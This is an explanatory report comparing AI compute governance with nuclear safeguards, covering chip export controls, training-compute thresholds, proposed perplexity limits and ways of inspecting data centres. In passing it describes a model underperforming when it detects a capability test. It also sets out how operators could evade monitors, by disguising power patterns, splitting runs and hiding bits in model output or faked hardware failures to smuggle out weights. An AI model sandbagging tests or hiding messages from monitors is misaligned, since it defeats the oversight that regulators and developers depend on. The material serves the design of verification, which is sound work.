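The controls have probably still held China back. Epoch AI's count gives China between 5 and 6 per cent of the world's leading AI chips, a small share for an economy that produces about a sixth of the world's output. The count may understate China's access to computing, since it could miss smuggled chips and does not show who rents computing abroad. China's government has also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's products. But such a low share would be hard to explain without the controls.

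The export controls have also coincided with the growth of a rival chip industry in China. Mills estimates that Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2025, when Chinese manufacturers held 41 per cent. Critics say the controls caused this by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers customers who could not buy the best foreign products. Sastry and colleagues note that others disagree, because China was already working towards independence before October 2022. Both explanations can be true, and market shares do not show how good the Chinese chips are or how many more China could make.

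If China's chip industry catches up, foreign governments will no longer be able to limit the country's computing power by refusing to sell it chips. They would need China's agreement to count the chips leaving its factories, and by then China would have less to gain from agreeing.

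## Where to set a limit on AI development

Governments that control AI chips still have to decide how much computing is too much. Limits on nuclear material can be based mostly on physics, but legislators and treaty drafters have had to choose limits for AI by judgement, and better training methods keep making those limits obsolete.

### How the IAEA chooses its quantities

The IAEA's significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. That is about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, or 125 kilograms at 20 per cent.

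These figures follow from the chain reaction. Neutrons appear throughout a lump of plutonium but escape only through its surface. As the lump grows, its volume increases faster than its surface, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. At the critical mass, each fission causes on average exactly one more. For a bare sphere, the critical mass is roughly 10 kilograms of plutonium or 50 kilograms of uranium-235. Bomb designers need less because they surround the core with metal that reflects neutrons back into it and compress the core with explosives. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts it to a quarter. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the IAEA's figure allows for manufacturing losses.

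Physics does not completely determine how much plutonium the IAEA should treat as enough for a bomb. The IAEA currently uses 8 kilograms, but the US Department of Energy has said that 4 kilograms could be enough, and some critics want the IAEA to use a figure as low as 1 kilogram.

The IAEA also sets a target time for detecting a diversion of nuclear material. It bases the target on how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming the state had prepared everything else in advance.

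| Material | Time to convert it | Detection target |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

Spent fuel takes longer because it is so radioactive that workers have to dissolve and separate it remotely. Low-enriched uranium still has to go through an enrichment plant. The target for metal is longer than the conversion time, so it is a compromise between how quickly metal can be converted and the cost of sending inspectors more often.

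### Compute thresholds in law and in draft treaties

Models improve gradually as developers add training compute, and nobody has found an equivalent of critical mass, an amount at which a harmless model becomes dangerous. Legislators have set compute thresholds at round numbers near the training compute of the largest models at the time, so that the rules apply to a few leading developers.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer does not need permission to train the model, but must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

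California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Developers must publish information about each such model when they release it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

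Several proposed treaties go further and would ban training above some level. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in four of them. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues. The other three, also from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

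| Law or proposal | Duties, monitoring or licences | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | None |
| California | Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | None |
| Scher and colleagues | From 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or 16 Nvidia H100 chips | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in training, or 10<sup>23</sup> in further training of an existing model |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
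| Miotti and colleagues | From 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | From 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s |

The computing thresholds for the proposed bans differ by a factor of 1,000. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, so the Scher draft would allow new models to use only a few times as much computing as GPT-3 did. The highest thresholds would allow 100 times the computing at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

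Experts also disagree about whether a threshold should rise or fall. The Commission can change the EU's number, but the Act gives no formula for doing so. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10<sup>26</sup> and review it periodically. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a threshold has to fall as training methods improve. They disagree because the thresholds serve different purposes. A regulator who wants to supervise only the few largest developers has to raise the number as everyone's training runs grow, while one who wants to keep a particular capability out of reach has to lower it.

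California's threshold may already be too high to cover even the leading models. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had each taken less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, many of them far less. These models included some that advanced the state of the art, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. If McCandlish's figures include all the training that California counts, these models fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic could still have duties under the law if it has trained a larger one.

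### A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations

An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Suppose that a chip with a top speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s delivers 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> in practice. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP then takes

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. How long that takes depends on how many chips the developer has.

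| Training compute | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

If better methods cut the computation needed for training tenfold, a model that used to need 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs only 10<sup>25</sup>. It is just as capable but now falls far below California's threshold, and a developer with 10,000 chips can train it in a month instead of most of a year. At Epoch AI's eight-month halving time, a tenfold cut takes a little over two years. Lowering the threshold to match would bring many more developers under the rule, and inspectors would have to look for clusters a tenth of the size, which are harder to find. A developer that still uses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP gets a model that would once have needed 10<sup>27</sup>.

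These training times make the IAEA's detection targets hard to copy. Stolen plutonium still has to be made into a weapon, but an AI model is ready to use as soon as training ends. Inspectors would therefore have to detect a forbidden training run before it ended. In the table's fastest case, they would have three days, a tenth of the IAEA's shortest target.

The Scher draft begins monitoring at sixteen chips. By the same arithmetic, sixteen chips would take about five years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> threshold at which the draft bans training, but six months to reach the 10<sup>23</sup> threshold at which it bans further training of an existing model. The chip limit is therefore a good safeguard against someone who trains a model from scratch, but a much weaker one against someone who starts from a capable model whose weights are public.

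### What a total leaves out

Developers can add capability in ways that use few operations, or that no threshold on training covers.

One is reinforcement learning, the stage in which a developer rewards a partly trained model for good answers. The EU and California both count the computation used in this stage toward a model's total, but an operation used there may add far more capability than one used to train the model to predict text. Epoch AI combines many tests into a capability index, and finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before. It dates the acceleration to April 2024, roughly when developers were increasing their focus on reinforcement learning. This timing is weak evidence that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, but comparisons between individual OpenAI models, discussed below, also suggest that it did.

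A company can also apply reinforcement learning to another developer's model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the company could use about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP without taking on those duties, about thirty times what the Scher draft would allow.

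Computing used to run a model does not count towards a limit on training. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 2 per cent of attempts, and a program can check the answers. With 150 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup>, or about 95 per cent. If the model has a trillion weights and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, all 150 attempts take about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Repeated attempts work for finding a flaw in a program, because the attacker can test each attack, but they help much less when checking an answer takes weeks in a laboratory.

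Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, is even harder to include in a total. For example, a model with a trillion weights, trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, would use about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to write a trillion tokens of worked solutions. Training a model a tenth of the size on those solutions would take roughly 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, because training uses about six operations per weight for each token. The smaller model can learn much of the larger one's skill at that kind of problem, yet the two steps together use less than 3 per cent of the computing used to train the larger model. The EU counts operations spent on writing training text, but a developer could get the solutions by paying for access to a rival's model, and might not know how many operations the rival used. Ansari adds that the European and American thresholds have relied on figures that developers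 report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

A compute threshold can still be useful for deciding which developers to examine. If it is set too low, developers of harmless models have to run some tests and file a report, whereas a ban at the same threshold would stop their work. This favours a low threshold for testing and reporting, with any restrictions based on the test results.

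### Limits on tested capabilities and on pace

Many developers already publish safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers use these frameworks to name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for it, a developer might ask novices to carry out the main steps of a simulated attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

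A limit on dangerous capabilities restricts the danger directly, so it still applies when training becomes cheaper. A small distilled model fails the test if it gives novices enough help with dangerous tasks, whatever its training compute. But the developer can run the test only once it has a model, and by then someone could steal the weights. A model that gives little help in the test may still be dangerous, because the testers may not have found the best way to use it, or it may have detected the test and underperformed. The parties to a treaty would need to agree on the test, the testers and the pass mark, and publish as little as possible about what makes a model fail.

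Another approach is to limit how fast AI may advance, as Altman and his colleagues suggested in 2023. This would be hard to do by limiting compute alone. According to Ansari, the training compute of leading models has doubled every six months, or quadrupled each year. Better methods also halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, which is equivalent to another 2.8-fold increase each year and brings the combined increase to about elevenfold. A freeze on training compute would stop only the fourfold growth. To hold the combined increase to a doubling each year, governments would have to cut permitted training compute by about 29 per cent annually. This estimate assumes that better methods do not depend on computing power, but researchers need chips to test new methods, so a freeze might also slow those improvements.

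Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a waiting period after a developer finishes a new model, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). During that period, the developer would not build stronger AI with internal models that could advance the state of the art. The limit is easy to state in days, but checking compliance would require records of what a company's own agents work on. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing related figures, including how much AI research is done by AI and how a company divides its computing power between uses.

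### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a different quantity. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the N tokens that actually came next the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>, then

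log-perplexity = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) ÷ N

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing each time between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Researchers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and also call the logarithm "pretraining loss".

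Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction. He expects more of them as log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be, and he expects current ways of checking models to work less well. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

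Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, endorsed the idea eight days later and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that crossed it.

When better pretraining methods cut the computing needed to train a model tenfold, a perplexity limit still covers the model, while a compute threshold misses it. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), speaking personally, prefers perplexity to compute.

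On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His main objection is that a limit on loss leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技 gives the figures, using a combined capability score that Anthropic calculates. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase finds that OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost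 three years later, although the models had become far more capable.

Kaplan also thinks developers could manipulate the number. With very little effort, they could change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without making the model weaker. Cheating to score well on a test usually takes some effort, but a limit of this kind would give developers a reason to score badly, which is easy. A state can't manipulate a plutonium measurement this way, because it can't make 8 kilograms of plutonium weigh 6.

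Scores are hard to compare even when developers report them honestly. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their averages per token are 1.0 and 0.71, and the second model appears to have nearly reached Pachocki's window. Developers could fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters in an agreed text, which is the same for every model.

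Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models will learn to do things their developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage. The company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, 凤凰网科技 reports.

How much a perplexity limit would slow AI is uncertain. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies, but if it does, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because developers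 who could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and staff into other parts of development.

These objections are strongest against a limit based on perplexity alone, and Pachocki's proposal already mentions other measurements. Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. An agreement that used several measures would need a rule for models that exceed some limits but not others. If developers had to stop at the first limit they reached, a loss limit could have caught GPT-4.5 and a capability limit could have caught o3, and a developer would gain little by manipulating one number. But this rule would also stop some models that were not dangerous, and governments would have to negotiate four limits without a physical threshold like critical mass to settle any of them.

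## Checking declared data centres

Under the fourth premise, inspectors must detect when developers breach whatever limit governments choose, while other states can still respond. This is easiest at sites that their owners have declared, and the IAEA has decades of experience with declared nuclear sites.

### An IAEA inspection cycle

A government first tells the IAEA where its nuclear facilities are and how they are laid out, and requires each operator to keep accounts of the material inside. A facility usually has several areas with separate accounts. The operator periodically counts and measures all the material in each area and submits an itemised list. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the list gives the type, quantity, physical form and location of the material, and any changes since the last report.

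Inspectors then visit to check the list. Baker describes much of this work as simple. They count containers, tip cans to feel their weight, use radiation detectors and send some samples to a laboratory. Quick, rough measurements of many containers would reveal large amounts missing from a few, while precise measurements of a random sample would reveal small amounts missing from many. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion.

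Inspectors also install cameras and close containers with seals that show whether anyone has opened them. If a seal is intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, the last measurement still holds and nobody needs to repeat it. Inspectors make some visits at random times. Operators must log certain deliveries on arrival and keep them on site for a set period, so that inspectors can check them against the log during a surprise visit.

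Finally, the IAEA calculates a material balance for each area by adding additions to the opening stock, then subtracting removals and the closing stock. With perfect measurements and nothing missing, the result is zero. If the IAEA finds a significant discrepancy, it asks the state to explain and may measure again, which sometimes means shutting down a production line.

### Measurement error at a plutonium plant

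At a large plant the result is almost never exactly zero. Take an illustrative plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. It starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, takes in 8,000, sends out 7,940 as product and waste, and ends with 250:

200 + 8,000 − 7,940 − 250 = 10 kilograms

An apparent shortfall of 10 kilograms exceeds the significant quantity of 8 kilograms, but it may only be an error in the estimate. Some of the plutonium is dissolved in acid, stuck in pipes or mixed into waste, so the operator has to estimate it. Suppose the error in the balance has a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the year's intake, or 80 kilograms. Even with nothing missing, the balance would then be off by 10 kilograms or more about nine years in ten.

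If inspectors accept one false alarm every 20 years, they have to ignore any shortfall below about 130 kilograms. A theft of 8 kilograms would have about a 6 per cent chance of setting off the alarm, barely more than the 5 per cent chance when nothing is missing. For a 90 per cent chance, the theft would have to be about 230 kilograms, enough for nearly 30 bombs.

Calculating the balance every month helps, because 1 per cent of a month's intake is only about 7 kilograms. If inspectors still accept only one false alarm every 20 years, a sudden theft of about 26 kilograms would set off the alarm 90 per cent of the time. A theft of 8 kilograms would set it off only about 8 per cent of the time. Monthly balances help less against someone who takes a little each month, so at such plants the IAEA depends heavily on seals and cameras.

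Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under the IAEA's standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons. Inspections may have deterred such attempts. But states that ran secret weapons programmes under these agreements usually relied on hidden sites, so some may have cheated there instead.

### Counting the chips

The same cycle works better for AI chips because inspectors can count them exactly, so measurement error can't hide a theft. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 96,000 chips, receives 8,000, removes 4,000 and ends with 100,000. The balance is zero. A balance of ten would mean either that ten chips were missing or that someone had made a mistake in the records.

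Baker sets out how inspectors could check such accounts. They would choose serial numbers at random from the operator's list and ask to see those chips. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were missing, 230 checks would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. To find any undeclared chips, inspectors would count the chips in the server rooms, compare the building with its floor plan and put cameras in rooms that supposedly contain no chips. During a visit they would watch the exits, in case staff moved chips out of a room before the inspectors reached it.

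A chip's serial number is useful only if nobody can copy it onto a dummy chip. One possible solution uses tiny manufacturing differences that give each chip a unique electronic fingerprint, but Ansari cites a researcher who thinks the method's security and feasibility need more work.

Even an exact count of chips doesn't show what they were used for. In nuclear arms control, a physical measurement could often answer the equivalent question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that would show whether an AI system will cause harm. Finding out whether chips trained a large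 model is a narrower problem, and there are several ways to approach it.

### Power and network measurements

Data centres already meter their electricity, and the amount they use limits how much computing they can have done. At the practical speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s per chip, a 25-megawatt cluster of 20,000 H100 chips would need 145 days and about 87 gigawatt-hours for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A site with these chips that used only 20 gigawatt-hours all year cannot have completed such a run. A site that used 100 gigawatt-hours might have completed one, or might have used the electricity for other computing, such as weather forecasting.

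The pattern of power use is more informative than the total. During training, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, often for weeks. When a model answers customers, power use tends to follow demand. Ansari reports that programs trained on power, network and chip-activity data have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model.

That accuracy would still produce many false alarms. If the program wrongly flagged 5 per cent of permitted jobs, an inspector looking for one forbidden run among 1,000 jobs would also have to investigate about 50 permitted ones. The program could serve as a first filter if the inspector had a better test for the jobs it flagged.

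The 95 per cent figure also comes from operators who were not trying to hide anything. A dishonest operator could run pointless calculations to disguise the power pattern, or have the chips exchange results less often. The computers that trained INTELLECT-1, a model developed across several continents, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. An operator could also split the training into smaller jobs. BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, took about 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, which could in theory be recorded as 58 separate jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

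In April 2026, Ansari knew of no published false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) has since reported measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also concerns physical signals that reveal what a computer is doing. Tests on a single chip are a necessary start, but inspectors would also need to know the error rate in a hall of 100,000 chips whose owner was trying to mislead them.

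### Records made by the chips

Records made inside a chip could be more precise. An H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and network traffic, but Nvidia designed these counters to find faults. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a compute meter and the easiest for a determined owner to defeat.

One stronger design places a second processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that erases its secret keys if anyone breaks in. The second processor would monitor and verifiably record the chip's work. Another design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few once engineers add protection against attacks that read secrets from a chip's power use.

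The owner has the chip, and a government could have a laboratory that can cut into it and rewire it. Ansari argues that the protection does not have to be unbreakable, because altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical and would leave damage for inspectors to find. An IAEA seal works the same way, since anyone can cut it but cannot easily hide the cut. The greater danger is a hidden flaw added at the factory, because every chip in a production run would have it and none would show signs of tampering.

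### Training snapshots and sampled reruns

A count of operations shows how much computing a chip has done, but not what the chip produced. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model, proposes a five-step method for finding out.

1. At random moments, built-in software briefly pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy. The chip records a hash, which is a short code calculated from the copy. Any change to the copy would change the hash, and nobody can work out the weights from the hash. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew it could load innocent weights just beforehand.

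2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. This includes the settings, the data in the order the model received it, and the complete weights at regular intervals.

3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes. They can do this at the data centre or have the chips sent to a neutral site.

4. For each hash, the developer must supply the matching weights and transcript. On a separate cluster that both sides trust, the inspectors rerun a few short stretches of the training. They start from one saved set of weights, train on the listed data and check that they end up close to the next saved set.

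5. If the transcript passes, the inspectors use it to check the rule itself. They can add up the training compute, look for forbidden data or test the finished model.

Inspectors need only one chip with an incriminating snapshot. If a share *u* of the owner's chips took part in a forbidden run, and a fraction *v* of those recorded a snapshot of it, then inspecting *s* chips succeeds with probability

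1 − (1 − uv)<sup>s</sup>

Suppose an owner with 100,000 chips uses 4,030 of them for a year on a run of 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95 per cent of the chips used in the run will have at least one snapshot from any given month. Inspecting five chips a month, or 60 over the year, gives a 90 per cent chance of catching the run.

Smaller runs are harder to find because they use fewer chips. At the same site, catching a run of 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take about 3,000 inspections a year, and catching one the size of GPT-3's would take about 24,000. A ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which the strictest draft treaty proposes, would therefore require far more inspections than one at 10<sup>26</sup>.

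Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP worldwide, if there were 10 million chips and each inspector examined 1,000 a year. That is slightly fewer than the IAEA has. On the same assumptions, the 20.2 million leading chips that Epoch AI now counts would require about 470 inspectors.

These calculations guarantee detection only for runs that use at least twice the permitted compute. A snapshot from early in a run does not prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped before reaching the limit. Inspectors can allow for this by looking for runs half as large as the limit.

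Short training runs are a more serious problem. If a developer trained a forbidden model on all 100,000 chips in three days, about a quarter of the chips would record a snapshot. Inspecting eight of the 100,000 would give a 91 per cent chance of finding a snapshot, but only after the model was finished. Inspectors could catch longer runs partway through by visiting often, but the scheme can prevent short runs only if the developer is afraid of being discovered afterwards.

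Nobody has yet shown that the fourth step is secure. Reruns never match the original exactly, because small rounding differences build up, so inspectors have to tolerate some deviation, which a cheat can exploit. Shavit's scheme builds on an earlier method of proving how a model was trained, which other researchers had already defeated. Shavit suggests making developers commit to their data before training starts, when they cannot know which weights the chips will record. But in some kinds of reinforcement learning, the model generates its training data during training, so the developer cannot list it in advance. This gap matters more now than in 2023, because developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

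Chips used to forecast the weather or simulate molecules produce no training transcript. Shavit would exempt some chips from recording until inspectors can reliably recognise such work, but a developer could try to hide a forbidden training run on the exempt chips. Many older chips also lack the security features that Shavit's scheme needs.

### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

Inspectors could leave existing chips as they are and record the traffic in and out of the building instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that sits on every cable between the cluster and the outside world and calculates hashes of the data passing through. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the developer keeps the data.

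Inspectors can later pick a hash and require the developer to bring the matching data to a secure facility. If the developer declared that a model had produced a certain answer, the facility reruns the model on the same question and compares the results. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false records, not on the total traffic. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

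The device also has to stop the developer from hiding secret messages in normal-looking traffic. Each data packet has technical fields whose values are partly arbitrary and could contain a code, so the device overwrites them with random numbers that neither side can choose alone. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a message too. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the developer can confirm that they receive only hashes. As a result, the two sides don't need to agree on a single processor they both trust, which matters because a rival could have tampered with such a processor at the factory.

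The largest remaining gap is in the model's answers. A model often chooses between several suitable words, and inspectors have to tolerate small differences when they rerun it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a developer could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In their worst case, 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At this rate, a developer could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in a little over two days. Most of this gap would close if reruns gave exactly the same answers. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software intended to make reruns match exactly with little loss of speed. Even if they did match, a developer could send messages by choosing when to fake a hardware failure, although Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at only about 1,000 bits a day. That is far too slow for stealing a model,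 but in two or three weeks a developer could send a page of text describing a flaw in an enemy's software.

Inspectors would also have to be sure that the cluster had no other connection, such as a radio transmitter or a signal sent through the power lines. The device is meant to keep the results of secret training from getting out, but it does nothing to prevent the training itself inside the building.

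Cankaya and colleagues have tested parts of the design only in software. Their simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built traffic-cleaning devices that work at the higher speed, so the design may be able to reach it too. But nobody has built the complete device or had experts try to defeat it. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

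### Which IAEA tools could work for AI

The IAEA compares information from different sources, so no single method has to be conclusive. Krawec groups these sources into what states report, what inspectors collect, and everything else, such as news articles and trade data. She identifies 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme and looks for an equivalent of each for model development and for computing power. She assesses each equivalent by how technically complex it would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could be ready.

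| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments, collected in one place | High |
| Voluntary reporting | Developers publish more about incidents, audits and safety tests | Medium |
| Itemised inventory | Data centres submit confidential lists of chips and other hardware | Low |

Independent researchers could build the database without anyone's permission. The IAEA's own version updates twice a day, and analysts then correct its automatic labels. Voluntary reporting depends on developers' goodwill, although Krawec thinks the threat of new laws might encourage them to report. The inventory gets a low rating because no international body can demand one.

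The earlier a tool comes in this order, the less it would generally reveal about a dishonest developer. A company planning a forbidden training run would not announce it, and could leave it out of a voluntary report. A compulsory inventory would require the company to account for its chips. Public information could still help inspectors choose sites to visit, for example if a company bought far more electricity than its declared chips could use.

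Krawec rates inventories low because the necessary institution is missing, not because chips are hard to count. Ansari's hardware taxonomy instead rates the technical readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, based on a literature review. "Deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or product, and "near-term" ones could be finished by engineers without fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. The table below lists the mechanisms most relevant to declared sites.

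| Mechanism | What it could establish | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips are present | Deployable |
| Coarse power monitoring | The most computing a site could have done | Deployable |
| Identifying training from activity patterns | Which jobs need a closer look | Deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Near-term |
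| Compute meter on the chip | How much computing it did | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training, as in Shavit's scheme | What the developer trained, and how | Requires R&D |
| Keys from several parties needed to start a run | That all of them approved it | Speculative |

Inspectors could therefore count chips now, but they could not reliably check what a hostile owner had used them for. Even the rating for physical inspection is generous if the owner is trying to deceive inspectors. Ansari also cites a study of AI auditing which concluded that audits designed to detect active deception were not yet feasible. Such audits would include short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample hardware.

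### Whether preparation could make the problem manageable

Baker concluded in 2023 that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI training would be no worse than ones that states had already overcome in nuclear arms control. His conclusion covers only training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and it depends on two conditions. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what is on them, and governments would have to set up an initial, incomplete inspection system that they could expand quickly once they wanted to.

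The second condition comes from the history of the IAEA, which at first inspected only research reactors because states would accept no more. During the 1960s it began inspecting all declared nuclear facilities, and in the 1990s many states gave it more power to look for hidden ones. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. In each case, experience with a limited system made a stricter one easier to accept.

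Baker's estimates of the inspection workload support his optimism. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections in 2019, while estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000. He also considered a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, far more than exist now. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation that used 10,000 of them for a year, inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips annually. That is about four times the number of items he estimates the IAEA examines.

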